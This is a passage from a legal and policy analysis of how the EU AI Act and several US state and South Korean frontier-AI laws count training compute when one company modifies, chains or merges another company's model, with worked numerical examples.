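It is less certain that all of Cursor's compute counts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with several attempts at each coding task. If Kimi K2.5 is an ordinary model, the narrower total applies, and that total may exclude the compute used to generate those attempts. Cursor would still be above the one-third threshold if more than a ninth of its compute counted. If Cursor did only reinforcement learning, the share that counted would fall below a ninth only if it trained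 on fewer than about one in 24 of the tokens it generated.

Cursor also appears to be the modifier. Moonshot said in a statement that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fireworks may therefore have held the weights on its computers during some of the training. But Cursor developed the model for its own product and sells it under its own name, so it probably had authority over the training.

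The Commission's final guidelines make it harder for Cursor to argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose. They count code as text and do not list coding models among their examples of narrow models. The Commission's 2025 draft had given some support to this argument, which Hacker and Holweg criticised because software serves almost every sector and coding involves many different tasks.

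If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor is therefore very likely the model's provider there. It would have to document its own training and summarise its own data, and it would have the full duties if Kimi K2.5 is a model with systemic risk. The AI Office would probably raise any problem in technical talks first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office intends to use its formal powers when such talks are not enough.

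Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The one-third criterion will not apply to that model, because there is no original model to compare it with. Whichever company places it on the EU market under its own name will be the provider from the start, with duties that cover the whole model.

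## What happens when modifications are repeated, combined or added to the original total?

Composer 2 is fairly easy to classify because Cursor started from one model and added about three times as much compute. The one-third criterion works well when there is only one modification to compare with one original model. But many modified models become the starting point for further versions. A company may also update its version every month or merge it with someone else's.

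After each delivery, the operator of a chemical site adds up all the stock on the site, regardless of who supplied it or which stock was there first, and compares the total with the same limits. A site with 9 tonnes of chlorine that receives another 2 tonnes has 11 tonnes and enters the lower tier, although the delivery was only 22% of the earlier stock. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk works similarly, because it applies to a model's total compute. The one-third criterion, which helps decide who the provider is, counts only the latest addition, so the two tests can give inconsistent results.

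### A small addition that crosses the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. The model is below the threshold, so its provider does not have to assess it for systemic risk. A second company trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result. The new model's total training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the second company used only 22% as much compute as the first.

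The April 2025 draft of the guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, gave two ways for a modifier to become the provider of a model with systemic risk. If the original model already had systemic risk, the modifier would become the provider by using more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the legal threshold of 10^25. If it did not, the AI Office would add the original's cumulative compute to the modifier's and compare the sum with the full threshold. This second test applied only if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

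Under the draft, the second company would have had to notify the Commission and assess the risks of the whole modified model. The AI Office reasoned that the original provider would not have assessed systemic risk, so nobody would if the modifier didn't. Hacker and Holweg supported the sum because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development among several actors.

The final guidelines leave out the sum. Their systemic-risk rules for modifiers apply only when the original model is already classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is that the draft rule would have been very strict for models just below the threshold. For an original of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification of just over 1% would have triggered the full duties.

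The Commission may also have expected its general rules on classification to cover such cases. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft discussed models with systemic risk only in connection with downstream modifications, whereas the final version has separate rules on classifying them and contesting the classification. But those rules assume the model has a provider, and in these cases it is unclear who that is.

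On the simplest reading, nobody has the duties for the modified model. The second company's modification is below one third, so that company is not a provider. The first company's model is still at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission's lifecycle rule does not add another company's independent training to it.

Orrick's view is that the original provider remains responsible for smaller modifications, which would put the duties on the first company. This fits the case badly, because the company would have to notify the Commission about a model that it did not train and may not know exists. If the company had released its weights openly, any user with enough chips could move the company into the Act's most demanding class.

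The third possibility is that the second company is the provider after all. Under Article 51, all computation used to train the model counts, whoever performed it, and the guidelines' annex includes the compute behind existing weights that a developer builds on. The modified model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk. The one-third criterion is only an indication of a significant change, and moving a model into the systemic-risk class could well be such a change even at 22%. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) also treats the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the overarching test.

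This third reading fits the purpose of the Act best. Otherwise, the same weights would bring the full duties if the first company had done the last 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training itself, but no duties if another company had done it. The reading is uncertain, though, because the European Commission removed an explicit rule to this effect. The second company could also point to the Commission's FAQ, which mentions only modifications above one third. The Commission would probably find it hard to fine the second company without first telling it that it counted as a provider.

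For a single modification, the gap is fairly small. It can arise only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because a smaller model plus a third of its own compute stays below 10^25. The total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25, and that excess is close to the 30% error the Commission accepts in estimates. If a company adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold for systemic risk. The modification is also 50% of the original, so the company is a provider under the one-third criterion.

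If the second company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model used, the much stricter replacement limit applies. Its modification used 60 times that much compute, so the company becomes the provider of at least an ordinary general-purpose model.

A small addition can also cross the lower threshold. If a second company adds 2 × 10^22 FLOP to a language model trained with 9 × 10^22, the total is 1.1 × 10^23. The original was probably not a general-purpose model, so it had no provider under these rules. The one-third criterion concerns changes to models that are already general-purpose. The second company has developed the first general-purpose model in the line and would probably be its provider under the Act's ordinary definition, even though it added only 22% of the original compute.

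### Do both sides of the fraction use the same total?

The discussion so far has used a single compute figure for each stage. But the guidelines' annex defines two totals for a model, the narrow one for parameter updates and the wider cumulative one, and doesn't specify which applies to a modification.

The choice can change the result. In the following example, the original developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP on parameter updates and 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data, and the modifier then used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on each.

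| What counts | Original, in 10^24 FLOP | Modification, in 10^24 FLOP | Modification as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow total for both | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Cumulative total for both | 9 | 4 | **44%** |
| Narrow for the original, cumulative for the modification | 8 | 4 | **50%** |
| Cumulative for the original, narrow for the modification | 9 | 2 | 22% |

The last two rows are hard to defend because they compare different totals. The replacement limits for unknown compute also suggest that the Commission wants the same total on both sides of the comparison. For an ordinary original, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, and 10^23 is a threshold for the narrow total. For an original with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, and 10^25 is a threshold for the cumulative total.

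Choosing between the first two rows is harder, because the guidelines don't specify whether the class of the original or of the modified model determines which total to use. The original is an ordinary model, which points to the narrow total and a result of 25%. But the modified model has a cumulative total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. For such models the guidelines use the cumulative total, which gives 44%. The replacement limits depend on the original's class, which slightly favours 25%.

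In a separate list of answers, the European Commission describes both the 10^23 and the 10^25 thresholds in terms of cumulative compute. This contradicts the annex, which is the better authority because it defines the two totals and explains what belongs in each. A modifier that wants to be certain its fraction is below one third would have to calculate it both ways.

### Five companies in a row

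Repeated modifications can add up to a large total even when each one is below one third. Suppose a model starts at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and five companies in turn take the latest version and each add compute equal to 30% of the total so far. The total grows 3.7-fold, to 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, and 73% of it comes from the five modifiers.

Which modifiers in a chain are providers depends on which model is the "original model", a term the guidelines don't define for chains. It could be the immediate predecessor, the first model in the chain, or the most recent model whose developer counted as a provider.

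| Company | Compute added, in 10^24 FLOP | New total | Share of immediate predecessor | Share of first model | Share of latest model with its own provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.90 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 5.07 | 30% | **39%** | **39%** |
| 3 | 1.52 | 6.59 | 30% | **51%** | 30% |
| 4 | 1.98 | 8.57 | 30% | **66%** | **39%** |
| 5 | 2.57 | 11.14 | 30% | **86%** | 30% |

If the immediate predecessor is the original, no company in the chain becomes a provider, however long the chain gets. This reading is the easiest to apply because each company needs to know only the total of the model it started from. It also measures how much each company has changed what it received. But the gap in the previous case no longer has an upper limit. Two more companies adding 30% each would take the total to 1.88 × 10^25 FLOP, and each addition would still be below one third.

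If the first model is the original, companies 2 to 5 are all providers. The ordinary meaning of "original" supports this reading, as does the guidelines' distinction between downstream actors and the original provider. But this reading becomes very strict late in a chain. Once the total has grown tenfold, a company that adds 3.4% to the latest version has used more than a third of the first model's compute. That company would have duties for a much smaller change than company 1 made.

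The last column follows because a modifier below the one-third threshold is not a provider. Company 1's version has no provider of its own, so company 2 still compares its work with the first model. At 39%, company 2 becomes a provider, and its version becomes the original for the companies that follow. Company 3 is then below the threshold and company 4 above it.

The rules for high-risk AI systems offer some support for this approach. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes the initial conformity assessment, the check required before a high-risk system goes on the market, as the reference point for judging later changes. The latest model with its own provider could be a similar reference point, since it is the last one that somebody had to document. This seems the most sensible of the three readings, but the Commission has not adopted it. Company 4 would also have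 to find out that company 2 was a provider and company 3 was not.

It is also unclear whether a company has to count the modifications made by the companies before it. In this chain, the answer doesn't affect who becomes a provider. With steps of 10% and a threshold measured against the first model, however, the fourth company would be the first to cross if all the earlier modifications counted, but the fourteenth would be the first if each company counted only its own compute. Counting only a company's own compute is closer to the guidelines, which refer to the compute used for the modification.

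If the model is an ordinary one, even a company that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification. If the first model is treated as the original, the four providers' documentation would cover 89% of the compute that the five companies added. On the last reading, documentation from companies 2 and 4 would cover 39%. No reading requires company 1 to publish a summary of its training data.

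The chain would have caused much less difficulty under the draft guidelines. The AI Office proposed a threshold for modifications of one third of the fixed threshold for general-purpose models, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. All five companies exceeded that figure hundreds of times over, so all five would have been providers. The fifth would also have owed the duties for systemic risk, if it could be expected to know the earlier total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, wrongly describes the one-third threshold as unchanged, and Hacker and Holweg wrongly describe the draft threshold as a third of the original model's compute.

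Which model is the original became important only when the Commission replaced the fixed figure with a fraction.

A similar sequence can occur when chemical suppliers deliver to one site. A site that starts with 3 tonnes of chlorine and receives five deliveries, each 30% of its current stock, ends up with 11.1 tonnes. The fifth delivery brings the site into the lower tier, and the operator has the duties because it controls the whole stock. But in the chain of models, each company controls only its own version and cannot change what the others have released.

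### Two modifications by one company

A company takes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains it with another 1.2 × 10^24, and releases the result. It later trains that version with 1.2 × 10^24 more. Each modification uses 20% of the original model's training compute, and together they use 40%. If the company instead compared the second modification with the total for its first modified version, 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the share would be 17%.

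Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether such modifications should be added together. It advises companies to track them continuously, because the Commission looks at a model over its whole lifecycle and counts training compute cumulatively. The lifecycle rule does not quite fit here, because it concerns development by the provider and this company is not yet a provider.

Adding the two modifications together is still the better reading. Otherwise a company could plan a 40% modification, release the model halfway through, and avoid the duties without changing the final model. Customers of the final version get the effects of both modifications, and the Commission's test is whether the model has changed significantly.

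Modifications should add up only if they are in the same model. If the company uses 20% to make a medical version and another 20% to make a legal version, both directly from the original, neither version contains more than 20% of additional training. The same applies if the company abandons its first attempt and starts again from the original. The count should include only the training runs that contributed to the version on sale, even if the company used much more compute on modifications overall.

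Regular updates are harder to assess because the guidelines set no period after which earlier modifications stop counting. A company that adds 3% of the original's compute every month reaches 33% after eleven months, just below the threshold, and passes it with 36% after twelve. If the twelfth update makes the company a provider, its documentation should logically cover all twelve, since the Commission would have counted them together. The company would then need records of training data it used a year earlier.

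Endal and colleagues describe two ways to deal with such uncertainty. A cautious company documents every modification, even if it may not have to. A more pragmatic one assumes that it has duties only when it crosses the compute threshold or clearly changes the model's behaviour, generality or risks. The cautious approach is much safer for frequent updates, because the company may be unable to recreate missing records. Measuring how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original could also capture the combined effect of many small changes, but the guidelines do not provide such a measure.

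A corporate group might try to avoid having its modifications added together by having two subsidiaries make one each. The guidelines explicitly attribute work done on a company's behalf to that company only when it is the original provider. But if the parent company planned both modifications and sold the result, it probably had authority over the training, and the Commission could reasonably treat both modifications as the parent's. If the subsidiaries really acted independently, they would form a short chain of modifiers.

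### Merging two versions of the same model

Adding the totals of merged models can count the same training run more than once, because several models can share it. This problem cannot arise with chemicals. Suppose two companies start from a base model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and each trains its own version with another 10^24. A third company then merges the two versions by averaging their weights. Each version has a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so adding the two totals gives 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. But the base model was trained only once, so the operations actually performed come to (6 + 1 + 1) × 10^24 = 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

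The guidelines' annex requires a provider that combines weights to include the compute used to train them, but it has no rule for weights that share a base model. Counting the base once is the better reading, because Article 51 refers to the computation used for training, and the base's 6 × 10^24 operations were performed only once.

Counting shared training repeatedly would also give absurd results. A developer can save several copies of a model near the end of a training run and average them. With ten copies from a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, adding each copy's total would give nearly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, although the developer did no additional training. The annex lists weight averaging among its examples, and the Commission is unlikely to have intended this result.

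A provider can avoid double counting by listing every training run behind the merged model and counting each run once. Suppose each version has 10^24 FLOP of separate training. If the two versions came from separate base models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, both bases would count and the total would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Versions of a single such base reach the threshold more slowly because the base is counted only once. Merging four of them gives exactly 10^25 FLOP, which is not over the threshold, and merging five gives 1.1 × 10^25.

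This method requires the third company to know where the versions came from. If neither developer has disclosed the base model, the company might count that model's compute twice and notify the Commission unnecessarily. An operator can also miscount chlorine, but each tonne is in only one place at a time, whereas model weights can be copied without limit and every copy results from the same computation.

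The total does not determine who the provider of the merged model is. The third company has used almost no compute itself, and the guidelines do not explain what counts as the modification when someone combines existing models.

| What counts as the modification | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The averaging itself | One version, 7 × 10^24 | About 0% |
| The other version's additional training, 10^24 | One version, 7 × 10^24 | 14% |
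| Both versions' additional training, 2 × 10^24 | The base model, 6 × 10^24 | 33.3% |
| The other version's total, 7 × 10^24 | One version, 7 × 10^24 | **100%** |

The first row is closest to the wording, because the averaging is the only computation the third company performed. But on that reading, a company could combine any number of models without crossing the one-third threshold. The last row counts the shared base as new training, which is wrong for the same reason as before. That row's count would make more sense if the versions came from separate bases, since all the training behind the second version would then be new to the first.

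The third row best reflects how much training the merged model has had since the base. The result is exactly one third, and the criterion requires more than a third, so even on this reading the company would not be a provider. Slightly more training in either version would make it one. But this reading could require the third company to summarise training data that it never had.

The case is simpler if the original provider made both versions and merged them itself. All of them then count as one model, and the company is already its provider. It only has to check whether the total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is still below the threshold for systemic risk.

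### Case-by-case assessment and designation

Neither of the European Commission's lists of answers explains how to treat small additions that cross the threshold, chains, repeated modifications or merged models. The guidelines instead provide for case-by-case assessment. Since the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could treat a company in any of these four cases as a provider if its modification significantly changed the model. Deliberately splitting a modification is therefore risky. But a company has to decide whether it has duties before it releases a model, and it can't be sure the Commission will later agree. It can ask the AI Office beforehand, but the answer would not bind a court.

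A similar problem exists for AI systems that work together. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four systems from different suppliers, and the first estimates how risky an operation would be for each patient. A routine update improves these estimates. The update probably isn't a substantial modification by itself, but two of the other systems rely on the estimates and may now receive inputs outside the range in which they were tested. CERRE leaves open how the law should assess such combined changes and who should be responsible for them.

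The Commission's other safeguard is to designate a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk, which it can do if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Designation does not depend on how the compute is counted, so the Commission could designate the merged model even at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission says it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model.

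The extra duties begin as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, but for a designated model they begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

Designation also does not make anyone a provider. If the company that added 22% is not the provider of the modified model, it does not owe the duties even if the Commission designates the model. The Commission would first have to decide that the modification was significant enough to make the company a provider, and it would have to know about the model. If each company in the chain of five compares its work only with the version before it, none of them has to tell the Commission anything, even after the total passes 10^25 FLOP.

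## How do laws outside the European Union count the computation of modified models?

Lawmakers outside the EU have also had to decide whose computation counts when one company modifies another's model. South Korea, California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the three US states as having enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. As of December 2026, only the Californian and South Korean laws are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

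The three state laws have no equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion. Their duties depend mainly on how much computation one developer has used, regardless of the original model's size.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 10^22. The fine-tuning adds one part in 12,000, bringing the total to 1.2001 × 10^26. At about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a common estimate for late 2024, it would cost $10,000. In the EU, the second company would be far below the one-third threshold. Under a law with a threshold of 10^26, it could have duties only if the first company's compute counted toward its total.

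### Two earlier American approaches

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer with a model just below the threshold could train it further and argue that neither run had passed 10^26. The Department of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions in more detail, but had not done so by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

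Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to track.

If a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and fine-tuning adds 2 × 10^25, or 22%, the total under this proposal is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the model took 9.5 × 10^25 and fine-tuning adds 10^25, the addition is only 10.5% and does not count, although the actual total is 1.05 × 10^26. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the proposal explicitly adds repeated modifications together. But it was designed for a developer that retrains its own model, and it does not specify who must report when several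 companies do the training.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. If someone fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, the result was also a covered model. With less fine-tuning, it was a "covered model derivative", a class that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed unreasonable risks of critical harm.

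In the example, the second company uses 10^22 operations, one three-thousandth of the bill's limit for fine-tuning. Its version would have been a derivative, and the first company would have had to consider it in its safeguards. For an open model, the first company might have had to anticipate changes by thousands of strangers.

The limit of 3 × 10^25 operations was a fixed number, like the one in the Commission's 2025 draft. It equals 25% of the original model's compute in the example, but would be only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning seemed to count only if the starting model was already covered. A company could apparently have doubled the compute of a 9 × 10^25 model by fine-tuning it and stayed outside the bill.

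SB 1047 covered some important modifications that need hardly any compute. The possible "post-training modifications" listed in a California State Assembly analysis of one draft include giving a model access to tools and removing its safeguards. Under the final bill, a copy of a model changed in such ways was a derivative. In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks.

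### California counts what the developer has used

California's current law, SB 53, dates from 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

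California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes "computing for the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts if the data is private.

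This wording closes the gap in the 2023 order for a company that retrains its own model. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later retrains it with another 2 × 10^25 has a frontier model.

The wording is less clear if the earlier model came from another company, because the law does not specify who must have carried out the original run. Taken alone, the wording suggests that the modified model in the example has a total of 1.2001 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. But most of the duties fall on frontier developers, which SB 53 defines separately. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification for such a model. The second company has used 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the amount required.

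A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model very probably does not have to count the compute used to train the original. A lawyer could argue that it must, because the specification includes the original run. But then everyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition, which would make it pointless. The legislature also stated that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that their models might need further legislation later.

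The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) advises companies that "substantially modify" large models to treat SB 53 as a compliance priority. This advice is sensible for a company whose own training might approach 10^26 operations, but the definition gives little basis for extending the duties to companies that use much less compute.

The drawback of counting only a developer's own compute is that a very large model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 9 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26. In the EU, the second company would be a provider because it added as much compute as the first company used. Cursor used about three times the compute of its base model, but in California that would matter only if Cursor's own training exceeded 10^26 operations.

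Under SB 53, a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model must publish a transparency report before it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This phrase is not limited to the developer's own models, so it could cover a modification of a competitor's open model, even if the modification used little compute. The law does not define a substantial modification, but large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they identify one.

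It is also unclear whether the original developer's duty to report incidents involving "its frontier models" extends to copies modified by another company. The law treats making a model available for others to modify as deployment, so the original developer of an open model must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks.

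California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. Any change would require new legislation. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The present rule is simple for a company that modifies a model because it needs only its own records, whereas under the EU's one-third criterion it also needs to know the original model's compute.

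### New York removed its rule on distilled models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it that December and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole article on frontier models and set it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million. An earlier text from the New York State Senate set no minimum cost for distilled models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)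 also describes the distillation rule without a minimum and applies the $5 million to developers instead, which does not match the text as passed.

Under this rule, a student model could have the same legal status as its teacher even though none of the teacher's compute was counted toward it. A student trained with 10^25 operations at a cost of $10 million would have been a frontier model, although it was far below the main threshold. But the rule covered only students that were smaller than the teacher, had similar or equivalent capabilities, and were trained by supervised learning. The teacher also had to meet the main definition, so the rule did not cover the student of a student. A small company that distilled one model would have had no duties, because these applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

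The 2025 text did not mention fine-tuning, and its definition of compute cost included only the "final training run". If the second company's fine-tuning was the final run in the example, the modified model cost only $10,000 to train and was not a frontier model. If the final run was the original developer's, the modified model was still a frontier model. In either case, the second company had spent too little for the duties to apply to it.

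The text addressed modification mainly through duties on the original developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether others could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A company that bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the developer's duties, even if it had not trained any model.

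The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains none of these three rules. It repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word, so the second company in the example will have no duties in New York either. A student model distilled with 10^25 operations will no longer be a frontier model. The teacher's compute probably doesn't count towards the student's total, because distillation trains a new model instead of modifying an earlier one.

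New York's version defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", a safeguard missing from California's definitions. If two companies agreed to split a training run and each used 6 × 10^25 operations, New York could treat them as one developer with 1.2 × 10^26. The definition would not cover companies that independently modify a model one after another. The new office that will supervise developers can adopt rules to implement the Act, and may use its annual reports, from 2028, to recommend changes.

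### Illinois considered an explicit rule

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the act counts computation as California does, including the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The act adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers, but the audit and the duty to publish a framework begin only in 2028.

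Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May 2026, the original developer of a frontier model would not count as the frontier developer of a modified version created by an unaffiliated company. The unaffiliated company would count as its frontier developer if it met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

The draft protected the original developer but left the modifier's position partly unclear. The modifier would still have needed to train the model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This most naturally refers to the modifier's own training, as in California, but it is less explicit than California's "the person has used". Under a strict reading, the original run could also have counted, so even a modification of 10^22 operations could have been covered.

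The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version that passed the Senate, omits both sentences about modified versions but keeps the rest of the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the enacted law closely follows the definitions in California and New York, so the omission probably survived. If it did, the second company in the example would have no duties in Illinois, and the original developer could not rely on an express exemption for the modified version.

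### South Korea counts the whole system

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the responsible ministry treats systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute as high-performance AI. Companies responsible for these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout each system's life.

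Compute is only one of the conditions, and a system must meet all of them, including representing the state of the art, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. (ZwillGen mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second.) The law firm Baker Botts also describes the drafts as combining a compute threshold with risk-based criteria. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicts that the rules will cover only a very limited set of models. The article presents the technical threshold as a difference from the EU, although the EU also has one.

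Unlike SB 53, the Korean rule counts the cumulative compute used to train a system, regardless of who used it. The modified model in the example would therefore probably meet the compute condition, with a total of 1.2001 × 10^26. It would be high-performance AI if it was also state of the art and met the remaining conditions.

It is harder to tell whether the second company would have the duties. Cooley says they fall on the operators of such systems, while ZwillGen says they fall on the developers. If they apply to any business that offers the system, the second company could have them after very little training. If they apply only to developers, the answer depends on whether light fine-tuning makes a company a developer. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act itself gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain each duty covers, although the decree and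 official guidelines add some. Of the four laws, South Korea's is the most likely to count the original model's compute for a company that only lightly modifies it.

### The rules side by side

If the second company had used much more compute to modify the same original model of 1.2 × 10^26, it would have reached SB 1047's limit at 3 × 10^25, become a provider in the EU above 4 × 10^25, and become a frontier developer in California only above 10^26. The last column of the table is for the original example, in which the modification used 10^22.

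| Law | What is added | Over which actor | Who is responsible in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | One developer | Original developer, for its own model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Cumulative training compute, with further conditions | Not clearly limited to one company | Original developer if all conditions are met; second company uncertain |
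| New York's RAISE Act, amended (from January 2027) | Same as California | One developer, or a group acting in concert | Original developer, for its own model |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Probably one developer | Probably only the original developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed (replaced) | Training compute and cost; separate test for distilled models | Not specified for fine-tuning | Original developer |
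| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning, tested separately from the original run | The company that fine-tunes | Original developer, including for the derivative |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training compute; fine-tuning not specified | Not specified | Original developer; second company unclear |

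## Does the computation spent on a modification show how much the model has changed?

The American laws depend mainly on how much computation a company has used. The EU's one-third criterion instead uses computation as a sign that a modification has changed the model enough to need a provider of its own. The European Commission (2025) expects that a model modified with this much compute "will display a significant change", but cites no experiments in its guidelines to support this.

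The expectation that more compute means a larger change could be wrong. A company might change a model a great deal with very little compute and have no provider duties, while another might use a lot of compute, end up with almost the same model, and have duties anyway. Finding out how often either happens requires measuring the change itself.

### Two ways to measure a change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it in the same series of outside expert reports as Erben and colleagues' report on training compute.

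One method compares capability profiles. Testers give a model tasks of known difficulty and estimate its level in each of four cognitive domains. They do the same for the modified version and calculate the distance between the two sets of levels. The study recommends the L1 distance, which adds up the differences and ignores whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |o1 − m1| + |o2 − m2| + |o3 − m3| + |o4 − m4|

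Here o stands for the original model's levels and m for the modified model's.

Suppose a model's levels on four capabilities are 3, 4, 2 and 5. One company raises the first level from 3 to 4, and another then raises the third from 2 to 4. The L1 distance, which adds up the differences in all the levels, is 1 for the first step and 2 for the second. From the original to the final model it is 3, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance between those two models would be about 2.2. Taking the largest single difference would give 2 and leave out the first company's change. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it includes every capability and can track successive changes.

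Successive changes add up under L1 only if they affect different capabilities or move the same capability in the same direction. If the second company had instead lowered the first level from 4 back to 3, each step would still have a distance of 1, but the final model would be at distance 0 from the original. The total compute, however, grows with every step, even if a later company undoes an earlier one's changes.

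The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its measure is called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected between two independent models of the same accuracy, and −1 means perfect disagreement. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, while a simpler one uses only the answers the models choose.

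For example, suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and they choose the same answer 90% of the time. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71.

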